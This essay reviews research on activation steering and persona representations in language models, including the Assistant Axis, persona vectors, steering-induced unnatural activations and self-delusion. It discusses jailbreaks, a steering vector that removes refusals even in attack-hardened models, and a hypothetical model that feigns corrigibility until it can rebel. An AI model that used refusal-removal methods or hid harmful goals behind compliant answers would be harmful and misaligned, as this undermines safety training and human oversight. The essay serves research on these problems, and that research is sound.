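In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped hundreds of personas in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, such as editor and ghost, using five system prompts per role, and answer the same 240 questions under each prompt. They then averaged the activations for each role, with separate averages for full role-play, in which the model never mentions being an AI, and partial role-play, in which it still calls itself an AI.

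Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variance in the resulting vectors. The direction that accounted for the most variance was very similar in all three models, with bards and ghosts towards one end and reviewers and consultants towards the other. The default Assistant lay almost at the reviewers' end. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the mean activation of the default Assistant minus the mean of the full role-play vectors.

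Steering away from the Assistant persona made the models more likely to adopt another one. When Qwen was told that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it ordinarily answered that a laboratory at Alibaba had developed it. With moderate steering, it answered that it was born in São Paulo. Very strong steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose.

A do-operation on the speaker's character would leave the speaker's origin unchanged, because the origin comes before the character. The steered model instead gave an origin that suits a human economist, as it would if it had inferred who was speaking. A simpler explanation is that Lu and colleagues selected the full role-play answers for not mentioning an AI, so the vector includes the difference between admitting to being an AI and not admitting it.

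The axis also doesn't determine which character replaces the Assistant. Angels and demons are about equally far from the Assistant, but Qwen gave harmful answers more often after playing a demon. In the economist example, the prompt named the profession, and the steering affected how completely the model took it on.

Lu and colleagues added the axis to versions of Gemma and Llama with only pre-training and had them continue phrases such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant end produced more completions about therapists and consultants and fewer about people with a religious purpose. The axis therefore seems to have represented helpful people before later training associated it with an AI.

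Models also move along the axis without steering. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, they stayed near the Assistant when users wanted help with code or writing, but drifted away when users talked about emotional problems or pressed them on the nature of AI. The latest user message explained 53–77% of the variance in a reply's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variance in the change from the previous reply. These results are only weak evidence for the suggestion by Li and colleagues that a model re-estimates hidden facts from the text each time, because a user's latest message usually reflects the whole conversation.

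To limit this drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum for the component along the axis. If v is the axis, scaled to length one, and τ is the minimum, then

h′ = h − min(v·h − τ, 0)v

With τ = 5, a component of 2 becomes 5 and a component of 7 stays at 7. They set τ near the Assistant's average value and applied the limit at every token. It helped only when they applied it at several layers at once (8 of Qwen's 64 and 16 of Llama's 80). They tested it on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, here by assigning it a persona likely to comply. The limit reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability.

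If the component encodes how probable the Assistant is, a minimum lets the prompt raise that probability but not lower it past a certain point. This makes a minimum different from both a do-operation and virtual evidence. About 40% of the harmful answers remained with the minimum in place. The model may also represent the assigned persona along other directions, or the Assistant itself may sometimes comply with harmful requests. The second explanation seems less likely to account for most of the remaining answers, because activations near the Assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers in a separate experiment.

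### Why the model chose the answer

Steering vectors for personas usually come from contrasting answers, but a speaker can have more than one reason for giving an answer. A comment on Alex Turner's post *Steering Llama 2 with contrastive activation additions* (2023) shows why this matters. The post describes vectors computed from multiple-choice questions. For corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction, the researchers subtracted the activation at the letter of the refusing answer from the activation at the letter of the accepting one.

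The commenter imagines a model that has harmful goals and behaves well only until it has a chance to act on them. When asked whether its developers may change its goals, it chooses the answer that agrees. The researcher also runs the model on the refusing answer, where the activations may represent whatever would lead such a model to refuse, such as a decision that it is time to rebel, cooperate openly, or pretend to be stupid. The vector would then contrast keeping up the pretence with dropping it, so adding the vector would strengthen the pretence. The commenter suggests that steering in the refusing direction might get the model to reveal what it was hiding.

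The vector's content depends on the probabilities the model assigns to different kinds of speaker. Suppose, for illustration, that it assigns 0.6 to a sincere speaker, 0.2 to a pretender and 0.2 to an open opponent. The sincere speaker and the pretender accept, and the opponent refuses. After an accepting answer, the probabilities are 0.75 for a sincere speaker and 0.25 for a pretender, while after a refusal the speaker is certainly an open opponent. The vector therefore contains both sincerity and some pretence. If the model instead assigns a probability of 1 to the pretender from the start, the vector contains no sincerity.

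A reply to the comment compares steering to changing someone's mood. A hungry person has learned to turn towards the doughnut shop at a certain crossroads, and near the shop, the smell makes them want a doughnut more. If we could add the difference between their mood near the shop and their mood far from it elsewhere, they would want doughnuts everywhere. This model of steering, which the reply acknowledges may be wrong, explains how a vector could have an effect even when further training on the same choice would not. But it assumes that the mood near the shop is a desire for doughnuts, and someone who goes there only to be seen might be in a different mood.

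The commenter also asks why one couldn't write the refusal into the prompt and let the model continue. One reason may be that a model can tell its own text from text someone else wrote for it. The written refusal would then be weak evidence about the speaker, while steering could make the model more inclined to refuse in its own words.

The post warns that a "corrigibility vector" may not produce the kind of corrigibility its makers intended. It also notes that Llama 2 is good at rationalising any multiple-choice answer. So the vector may partly reflect the model preparing to justify a given letter, which requires no hidden goals.

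Persona vectors have a related problem, because they are computed using answers from a model that was told to show the trait. A vector for cruelty contrasts these answers with ones from a model told to be kind. Both sets of answers follow instructions, so the effect of following instructions should cancel out. But playing a villain is further from the model's usual behaviour than playing someone kind, so the vector may include acting a part as well as cruelty.

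### A character, a performance or a style

Steering could install a character who has the trait and acts on it, a performance in which the Assistant plays someone with the trait, or only a style, which changes how the answers sound but not what the speaker decides. Two tests would help distinguish these. A style should not affect choices that require the speaker to give something up, and a performance should end when somebody tells the speaker to stop acting.

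Many persona experiments include neither test. For example, *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* uses datasets of questions about whether the model would say certain things, and a psychopath and an actor playing one would give the same answers.

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, applied the first test to Qwen 2.5-7B. They computed a vector for altruism from answers to moral dilemmas, then had the steered model play economic games. In one game, it decided how much of $100 to give another player. It gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with it. The vector therefore changed the model's decisions as well as its wording, although the money was imaginary.

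Steering with a forgiveness vector gave a different result. As steering became stronger, another language model rated the answers as more forgiving, but in several games the decisions became less forgiving. After a partner had betrayed its trust, the strongly steered model often sent only about $30 and described this as a careful step towards rebuilding confidence. The vector seems to produce a style of talking about forgiveness, though the behavior could also fit a cautious but forgiving character, since people do restore trust in small steps.

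Sun and Zhang also computed a vector for expecting altruism from others. It changed the model's predictions about other players more, and more consistently, than the vector for the model's own altruism did. If the model normally associates being generous with expecting generosity, then steering its own altruism did not fully produce the expectation that goes with it.

In the second test, Maiya and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B eleven personas, such as sarcastic or poetic, using system prompts, steering or fine-tuning. They then added instructions, such as one to ignore any role-play and respond naturally, and used a classifier to judge whether the persona was still recognisable. Personas from system prompts often disappeared. Steered personas lasted much better in Llama and Gemma but did poorly in Qwen. Fine-tuned personas lasted best on average.

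The persistence in Llama and Gemma rules out the simplest kind of performance, but it could reflect either a style or a character, because the researchers kept adding the vector regardless of the instruction. A judge model found the fine-tuned answers more coherent than the steered ones in 78–94% of comparisons. The steered answers were also sometimes exaggerated. In one example, Llama's sarcasm about vaccines turned into capital letters and a very long hyphenated word. Such exaggeration looks more like a style pushed too far than like a sarcastic character.

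A better experiment would combine the two tests by steering the model towards altruism, having it divide money, and varying whether the other player will learn who made the decision. If steering only changes the model's style, the amount it gives away would stay the same. If steering produces a performance for an audience, the model would give more only when the other player will learn who decided, whereas if it produces a character, the model would give more in both cases. Developers have also steered a model's representation of being tested, which could be another way to vary the audience.

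The role vectors of Lu and colleagues offer a second approach. Some roles have one vector from full role-play and another from partial role-play. Steering with each and then telling the model to stop acting would show whether the vectors capture the difference between inhabiting a role and borrowing its features.

It is also unclear whether the network or a character it simulates would be performing. Marks and colleagues describe two opposing views. In the first, the network has its own aims and uses the Assistant as a mask, as in the commenter's example. In the second, the network only simulates, and the Assistant is like a person inside the simulation. A pretender could still appear in the second view, but as another character the network predicts. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the second view is.

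### Fine-tuning that amounts to a steering vector

If fine-tuning mainly changes a model's estimate of who is speaking, a single vector might reproduce its effects. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that a single vector did so in several cases. They trained Gemma 3 12B to consistently choose either risky or safe options, without labelling the options as such. Afterwards, the model could describe itself as risk-seeking or risk-averse.

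Wang and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights, and restricted it to one layer. This addition can change the activations differently for every input, but it changed them in almost the same direction at all 40 token positions they examined, half of which came from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. They then trained one fixed vector instead and applied it just before the answer for every prompt. The steered model described its attitude to risk at least as accurately as the fine-tuned one.

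Their explanation is that the model already represents attitudes to risk and uses that representation in many tasks, so training only has to shift it. This fits the idea that training examples are evidence about who is speaking. Training on a long series of risky choices would leave a fixed shift towards a risk-taking speaker, much like a changed prior.

In other tasks, the model had to work out which city or mathematical function a code name stood for. The vector worked when the researchers added it only at the code name, so it changed what the name referred to rather than who was speaking. When they retrained the vector for the same function from different random starting points, the resulting vectors pointed in quite different directions. Several vectors may therefore produce the same behaviour but could differ in their side effects. In another task, the model learned to take risks only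 when a trigger appeared in the prompt. A constant vector could produce this conditional behaviour, but neither the vector nor LoRA let the model reliably report that it had a trigger.

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) tested more broadly whether a persona is a single variable. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe answers about one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often the models gave unsafe answers about other subjects, such as home repairs. They converted each rate to a probit, the value below which that share of a standard normal distribution lies, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

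If a single variable controls the unsafe rates in both domains, the two rates should fall on a straight line on this scale. Let z be the strength of the unsafe persona, and suppose the probit of the unsafe rate is a₁ + b₁z for medicine and a₂ + b₂z for home repairs. Changing z then moves the model along a line with slope b₂/b₁, no matter how the training changed z. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained all the layers, the results for all five models lay close to one such line (R² = 0.97) across many training settings.

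But the slope changed when they trained only part of the network, to 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three. Training the last layers can therefore make medical answers unsafe with less effect on answers about home repairs, which one shared variable can't explain. For sycophancy, the slope was about 1 in both cases, so sycophancy behaves more like a single adjustable variable than unsafe advice does.

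Steering did not reproduce the effect of depth. Mukherjee and colleagues computed vectors from unsafe and safe medical answers and added them at different layers of Qwen2.5-14B. The vectors worked best in the middle of the network, and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth. The measurements were noisy, especially in the early and late layers, where steering produced few unsafe answers of any kind. Still, fine-tuning the last three layers taught the model to give unsafe medical advice, while adding a vector there often had little effect. The fine-tuning must therefore have done something at those layers that this vector did not.

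## Whether steered activations resemble ones the model produces naturally

Researchers who test steering usually assume that later layers process a steered activation much as they would one computed from text. During training, those layers receive only activations computed from text, so the model's response to any other kind may reveal little about the world it is simulating.

Calling a steered activation unnatural can mean that no prompt produces exactly that activation, that it lies far from the activations the model computes on ordinary text, or that this distance changes the model's behavior. Each claim needs separate evidence, because an activation that no prompt produces can still be very close to one that a prompt does produce, and an activation far from all natural ones can differ from them only in a direction that doesn't affect later layers.

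### Why no prompt produces exactly the same activation

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that steering almost always produces activations no prompt can produce. Their proof starts from the fact that a vocabulary is finite, so one could in principle list every possible prompt. Each prompt gives one activation at a given layer and position, so one could list those activations too. But an activation is a vector of real numbers, and no list can contain all the real numbers, so nearly every point in activation space is unreachable by any prompt.

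It remains possible that a steering vector happens to carry one prompt's activation exactly onto another's. Let h be the activation at some token of the steered prompt just before the vector d is added, and h* the activation at some token of a candidate prompt. All three depend on the model's weights, Θ. The two prompts match when this function is zero:

g(Θ) = ‖h*(Θ) − h(Θ) − d(Θ)‖²

A transformer made of smooth functions is real-analytic in its weights, which means that near any setting of the weights, a power series gives its output exactly. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as x² − 1 is zero at only two points on a line. So if g is nonzero for even one setting of the weights, randomly chosen weights produce a match with probability zero. Because the prompts can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the probability that any of them matches is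 also zero.

For a random vector, such a setting is easy to find. If the vector is zero, g just compares the activations of two different prompts, which Nikolaou and colleagues had already shown are almost never the same. They had also shown that ordinary training preserves this property. A difference-of-means vector is harder because it depends on the same weights as the activations. For this case, Mishra and colleagues construct suitable weights explicitly, on the mild assumption that the texts in the contrast set vary in length and wording.

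One can also build a vector that produces a match at a chosen token, by subtracting the steered prompt's activation there from the candidate's. To produce a match at the next token too, the same vector would have to equal the difference between the two prompts' activations at that token, and the proof shows that it almost surely doesn't.

### Searching for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues also looked for matching prompts in three small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They used one vector that stops a model from refusing harmful requests and another for an evil persona, with ten prompts for each.

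Their main method tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, and moves on to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from natural activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token every time. This is a strict test because the activation at the first position depends only on the first token. To pass, the steering vector would have had to turn one token's activation into another's.

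When the researchers took the nearest token at each position anyway, they mostly got the original prompt back, even at high steering strengths. Continuing from that prompt produced unsteered text. The vector had moved the activations away from their usual values without bringing them closer to those of a different token.

They then placed up to 64 examples of harmful requests and compliant answers before the request. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama often stopped refusing, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a long series of examples changes an activation in many ways unrelated to refusal, so the total distance can grow even if the part that controls refusal gets closer to its steered value.

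Other attempts to match the steered activations also failed, including automatic prompt optimisation and trained prefixes that need not correspond to real tokens. In one attempt, Llama copied the steered answer word for word when told to, but its activations still didn't match the steered ones.

### What an exact mismatch leaves open

Suppose that activations were single numbers and that prompts could produce only whole ones. Adding 0.4 to an activation of 7 would give a value no prompt produces, but so would adding 0.000001, which would hardly affect the model's later computations. The theorem likewise applies to almost any change to the activations, however small, so it can't show that steered activations differ much from natural ones.

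If no two prompts share an activation, as in the earlier result, then "Where is Paris?" and "Where's Paris?" have different activations, though a model may treat them almost identically. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues propose that steering and examples both change a belief. Mishra and colleagues use their theorem to argue against this account, concluding that steering and examples are not mechanistically equivalent. They are right about the activations, but the belief formula concerns the probability of an answer, and many different activations can give the same probability.

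The theorem also concerns real numbers, whereas computers round. An activation in a Llama model with a billion parameters consists of 2,048 numbers. At 16 bits each, there are about 10^9,864 possible activations. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^10,000 prompts of 2,000 tokens, so some prompts must share an activation at their last token. A match on a real computer therefore can't be ruled out by counting alone, although nobody has found one. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover this rounding. They also leave open whether some prompt produces an activation close to a steered one, which matters much more for behaviour.

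One of their own experiments shows that different activations can produce similar behaviour. They made models begin their answers with the word "Here" instead of steering them, and counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of the usual refusal phrases. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the success rate was 4% with no attack, 93% with "Here" and 99% with steering, so a single word of text produced much the same behaviour as steering. For a version of the model trained further to resist such attacks, "Here" never worked, but steering still succeeded 91% of the time. Another prompt might succeed where "Here" fails, so this doesn't prove that no prompt could produce the steered behaviour, but it does show that success with steering is poor evidence that a prompt would work.

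### How far interventions move activations

An edit can produce an unnatural activation even when every number in it comes from activations on ordinary text. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a disc. Suppose the natural activations for some class of texts fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, so the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Replacing the first number of (0, 1) with that of (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is √2 ≈ 1.41 from the centre.

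Grant and colleagues prove that if natural activations form a convex shape, meaning one without dents or holes, such patches are guaranteed to stay inside it only if the shape is a box with sides parallel to the axes. In that box, each number in an activation can take any of its values whatever the others are. But a network that represents correlated facts will usually have correlated numbers too, so its natural activations are unlikely to form such a box.

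They then tested three kinds of edit in language models: adding a difference of means, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and patching along directions found by a search. For each, they computed the earth mover's distance between edited and natural activations, which is the average distance the points in one set must move to match the other. As a baseline, they compared natural activations with one another. All three kinds of edit produced distances above the baseline, even when they changed the model's behaviour as intended.

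### When the distance matters

Some of this distance is harmless. If the next layer multiplies an activation h by a matrix W, and v is a direction for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v doesn't change the layer's output. If later layers use only the sign of some component, changing it from 2 to 9 has no effect, even if 9 never occurs naturally.

A more worrying possibility is that an edit produces the expected answer through a part of the network that ordinary text never activates. Grant and colleagues construct a small example in which an activation has four numbers and feeds into three units. Each unit outputs zero unless its input is positive, and the network labels a text A if any unit is active:

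- unit 1 receives 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5
- unit 2 receives h₂ − 0.5
- unit 3 receives h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

Each label has two natural activations. The mean for A minus the mean for B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding this vector to the B activations should turn them into A activations.

| Text | Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A text | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
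| Second A text | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| First B text | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second B text | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B text, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second B text, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Steering changes both labels to A. But for the first B text, it does so only through unit 3, which no natural text activates. A researcher who looked only at the labels would conclude that the vector had set the variable the network uses to recognise A.

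Grant and colleagues point out that moving the steered activation to the nearest point between the two natural A activations removes the effect. That point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the mean of the A texts, and it activates none of the units. So in this network, an activation can lie between natural A activations and still not count as A.

Unit 3 can also change the network's output in only some contexts. Suppose it feeds into a third label, C, which the network otherwise chooses only when the context provides a strong enough signal. The steered text still gets the label A in most contexts, but a signal of 0.9, which is too weak to produce C for any natural text, now makes the network choose C. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change, and finding all such changes would require testing every context.

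They built the example to show that this can happen, so it isn't evidence of how often it does. Their evidence that distance matters in trained networks comes from artificial data with ten classes. They searched for directions to patch along either by whether the patched network gave the right answer or by whether the patched activations resembled natural ones. Directions found by resemblance transferred better to other classes, and smaller distances in training correlated with better transfer (R² = 0.73). They caution that reducing the distance lowers the risk of activating hidden parts of a network but doesn't eliminate that risk.

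### Stronger steering and worse text

In language models, the most visible sign of trouble is that text deteriorates as steering gets stronger. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, measured this for 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept, whether it addressed the user's instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

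overall score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer scores 0 overall if any of its ratings is 0, as when it mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but doesn't address the question.

Wu and colleagues chose the best steering strength for each concept, but difference-of-means vectors still scored 0.239 on average and sparse autoencoder directions 0.165, while prompts written by another language model scored 0.894. The best steering method, which trains a direction both to detect a concept and to produce it, scored 0.543. With every method, stronger steering made answers less relevant to the instruction. In the earlier layers they tested, it eventually made the concept less evident too.

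Later methods had narrowed the gap by mid-2025 but not closed it, according to Zhengxuan Wu's post *On representation steering* (2025). The post suggests steering may still be preferable for suppressing a concept reliably, because a user can persuade a model to ignore instructions in its prompt. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) again found that simple prompting and fine-tuning beat some of the leading steering methods.

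In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods on the same two Gemma models, using 15 measures, including mathematics, general knowledge, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. Some steering methods now beat prompting on the AxBench score, but any that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects on average. Side effects generally grew with steering strength.

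They also tested the methods on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table gives results for Gemma-2-2B relative to the unsteered model in the same language, first for English and then averaged over the other languages. The trained method, from *Steer Like the LLM*, acts at every layer with a strength that varies from token to token.

| Method | Gain in concept rating | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
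|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Trained imitation of a prompt | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |

The difference-of-means vector expressed the concept equally well in the other languages but did more than twice as much damage to the text. The vector may fit the activations of English text and push those of other languages further from their natural range, which would explain the extra damage. The table doesn't establish this, since a small model's fluency in Korean may simply be easier to disrupt.

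Worse answers don't always mean unnatural activations, either. If steering makes a model treat a text as entirely about bridges, an answer about bridges that ignores the question could be a good prediction. Yang and colleagues also found that weak steering sometimes improved scores on unrelated tasks, and that reversing the vector removed the gains or turned them into losses. Those effects must come from the content of the vector, because a general disturbance would lower scores in both directions.

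A loss of fluency is harder to explain by content alone. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) reports that as steering gets stronger, its effect on the target levels off while repetition increases sharply. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether unnatural activations are responsible. They trained a diffusion model, the kind of network often used to generate images, on a billion activations from ordinary web text, so that it learned what natural activations look like. After adding a steering vector, they mixed random noise into the activation and had the diffusion model remove it, which pulled the activation back towards the natural range.

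This repair made the text more fluent at the same concept rating, so it did more than weaken the steering. It helped with sparse autoencoder directions and persona vectors in Llama models with 8 billion parameters, and with difference-of-means vectors for positive sentiment in a smaller Llama model. In the sentiment test, it helped most when the steering vector was longer than the average activation, and diffusion models trained with more computing power gave better results. Distance from natural activations therefore seems to cause part of the damage, but how much is unclear because the repaired text was often still poor. In one comparison of evil personas, Luo and colleagues compared repaired and unrepaired answers at a matched fluency of only 34 out of 100.

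### Steering around a loop

Another way to keep activations natural is to follow their shape from the start. Adding more of a vector moves an activation along a straight line, but the natural activations for a concept may lie on a curve. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, studied this with questions such as "Which day comes four days after Monday?" They averaged the activations of Llama 3.1 8B over all questions with the same answer. The seven averages formed a loop, with the days in order and Sunday next to Monday, and the averages for the twelve months also formed a loop.

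The model's predictions also form a loop, because it gives most of the probability to the right day and most of the rest to the days on either side. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted one smooth curve to the activations and another to the predictions. For two points on the activation curve, they measured the distance along the curve and in a straight line, then checked how well each matched the distance between the corresponding points along the prediction curve. The table also includes letters and ages, whose activations lie on open curves.

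| Concept | Correlation for distances along the curve | Correlation for straight-line distances |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

They then steered the model from one value to another by replacing its activation with a series of 50 points along either the curve or a straight line. On the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most probable answer changes to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. On the straight line, probability jumps between days that aren't neighbours, and halfway along, words that aren't days are sometimes more probable than any single day.

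If the seven days are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre and between 0.8 and 1.2 from every day. An activation there doesn't clearly represent any day, and no ordinary question would produce it.

Wurgaft and colleagues measured how natural the steered predictions were by adding up their distances from a curve fitted to natural predictions. For weekdays, the total was 0.34 when they steered along the activation curve and 0.93 when they steered along a straight line. For months, the totals were 0.36 and 1.09. They also searched for activations that would produce natural predictions all the way from one day to another. These activations lay closer to the activation curve than a straight line did, although the search did not require this.

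These concepts are unusually convenient to test because weekdays have a known order and the day itself is the answer, so the model had to predict only a single token. Wurgaft and colleagues also steered at layer 28, which left few layers that could use the day for anything else. They leave refusal and sycophancy for future work, and it isn't obvious what curve truthfulness would follow. The curve An and colleagues fitted through historical eras gave mixed results.

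### Does a natural activation make steering more like a do-operation?

Steering along the curve resembles a do-operation in that it replaces the activation, so the new day doesn't depend on the day the question implied. Clamping does the same, unlike adding a vector. Steering along the curve also resembles a prompt, because each point on the curve is close to an average of activations that real questions produced. The later layers therefore receive roughly what they would have received from a question with that answer.

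The difference matters when a variable has causes. In the earlier example, 4% of untruthful speakers and 36% of truthful ones are experts. Steering along a curve fitted to average activations, from untruthful texts to truthful ones, would therefore raise the model's estimate of expertise from 0.04 to 0.36. Every activation on the curve could be natural, but steering would still act like observing truthfulness rather than like a do-operation.

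To imitate a do-operation while keeping the activations natural, a researcher would need a surface with one coordinate for truthfulness and another for expertise, and would move along only the first. Wurgaft and colleagues show that this is possible in a simple case. They assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a five-by-five grid and had the model read a random walk across it. The resulting activations formed a curved sheet, and steering along one of its coordinates moved the model's predictions up or down the grid while hardly affecting their horizontal position. But the walk had visited every combination of row and column. Truthful non-experts exist too, so a similar surface for truthfulness and expertise is at least conceivable.

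If a common cause completely determines two variables, a do-operation that sets one without changing the other creates a combination that never occurs in ordinary text, and this may require an unnatural activation. Luo and colleagues repair steered activations with a diffusion model trained on natural ones. The diffusion model has no information about which variable the researcher meant to set, and it might restore the usual correlation by changing the other variable too, against the researcher's intention. Luo and colleagues measured only the target concept and fluency, so their results don't show whether this happens.

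An activation can also be natural on its own but out of place in its context. The diffusion model processes one token at a time, so it would accept an activation typical of a truthful speaker in the middle of an obvious lie. Prompting doesn't create this problem, because the model computes the activations at all positions from the same text.

A researcher could distinguish how natural a steered activation is from how closely the steering resembles an intervention by steering towards truthfulness in three ways: with a matched vector, with the same vector followed by the diffusion repair, and along a curve of averages. The prompt would not mention truthfulness or expertise. If the model's estimate of expertise stays at 0.2 with the matched vector but rises after the repair, the repair has made the activation more natural and the steering less like a do-operation.

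## What happens when the model reads text it wrote under steering

Each word a steered model writes joins the context, and the model treats it as evidence about the author, like any other text. If a vector sets a speaker's truthfulness but leaves the estimate of their expertise at 0.2, the first accurate answer may still raise that estimate, because experts give accurate answers more often. From the second sentence on, the output reflects both the steering and what the model infers from the text it has already written.

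### Predicting a choice and making one

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with an example of two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns to predict the expert's choices from records that don't include the prize's location.

The model predicts the expert well. It gives each box a probability of 0.5, and once the expert has opened box 1, it infers that the prize is in box 1 and correctly predicts a prize. But suppose the model takes the expert's place and picks a box by sampling from its own predictions. If it picks box 1, it treats this choice as if the expert had made it and again predicts a prize with certainty, but half the time it finds the frog. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

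With θ for the location of the prize and a for the choice of box, the two ways to update are

P(θ | a) = P(a | θ) · P(θ) / P(a)

P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ)

The first formula is right if someone who knew θ made the choice, and the second is right if the model made it without information about θ. A model should condition on what it receives from outside and treat its own outputs as interventions. It should learn from the results of its actions but not from the fact that it took them. Training only on other people's text doesn't teach a predictor this distinction, so it applies the first formula to everything in its context. The error disappears if something else in the context already reveals θ, because the choice then adds no information.

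*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a stock trader who knows whether a share is about to rise or fall and so always makes a profit. A model trained on these trades, but not given the trader's private knowledge, buys or sells at random when it takes the trader's place, and expects a profit either way. If we steered it to buy, it would expect a profit as though it had evidence that the share would rise. A do-operation on the trade would instead leave the chance of profit at one half.

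Douglas and colleagues also describe how this could happen in a language model. A user asks about a research paper, and the model happens to write "Maxwell" although its prediction of the author is uncertain. It then treats its own answer as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper, and repeats the claim with more confidence.

### Two possible authors

In an invented example, a diary is equally likely to be by Ann or Ben. Each of Ann's sentences is gloomy with probability 0.8, and each of Ben's with probability 0.2. A model continuing the diary writes a gloomy first sentence half the time. A gloomy sentence raises the probability that Ann is the author to 0.8, and a cheerful one lowers it to 0.2.

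The average over many runs is still 0.5, because 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. In each run the model's first guess favours one author, and later sentences tend to confirm that guess. This is fine if the diary is fiction, because its only author is the one its text implies, but it is a delusion if a real person wrote the diary and the model is meant to identify them.

Steering upsets this balance even in fiction. Suppose a vector makes the first sentence gloomy with probability 0.95 but doesn't affect the model's estimate of the author, and the researcher then removes the vector. The average probability that Ann is the author becomes 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77. The table shows what happens after several gloomy sentences. If the model treated the gloomy sentences as interventions, both probabilities would stay at 0.5.

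| Gloomy sentences written under steering | Probability of Ann | Probability that the next unsteered sentence is gloomy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

A researcher who looked only at the later sentences would see that the gloom had lasted and the author had changed, and might conclude that the vector represents Ann as well as gloom. As with anachronisms, the researcher can check this by asking about the author before the steered model has written anything.

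One remedy for self-delusion is to train the model on its own outputs. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this training removes the delusion in a simplified kind of decision problem, and their experiments with small models on simple games support the result. The new training data includes cases where the model guessed wrong, so the model learns not to treat its guesses as reliable evidence. Chat models usually receive training of this kind and may already discount some of their own guesses. But that training normally uses text from the unsteered model, so it doesn't teach the model to discount words that steering caused it to write.

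### Replacing a prompt token with a steered one

If a model uses its own words as evidence, a researcher may not need to keep steering it. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) starts with the narrower question of whether changing the activation at one token can have the same effect on later tokens as adding a token to the prompt.

Later tokens read earlier ones through attention heads. A head computes a query q from the activation at the current token, and a key k = W_K h and a value v = W_V h from the activation h at each token it can read. With d for the length of the query, token j receives the weight

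a_j = exp(q·k_j / √d)

and the head outputs the average of the values with these weights. Adding a prompt token p after the last token t adds one key and one value to this average. Steering adds a vector r to the activation at t, which changes a key and a value that are already there.

To imitate the longer prompt, the steered token has to stand in for both t and p. Its weight must equal a_t + a_p, and its value must equal the weighted average of their two values. For example, if the weights are 3 and 1 and the values are the single numbers 10 and 2, the steered token needs a weight of 4 and a value of 8.

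Moving the activation at t a quarter of the way towards the activation at p gives the right value but a weight of only about 2.3. The vector therefore needs a second part that raises the weight without changing the value. Zhu and Zhu prove that such a vector exists if adding some direction z leaves the value unchanged (W_V z = 0) but changes the attention score (q·W_K z ≠ 0). With this vector, the head's output is exactly the same as with the added prompt token.

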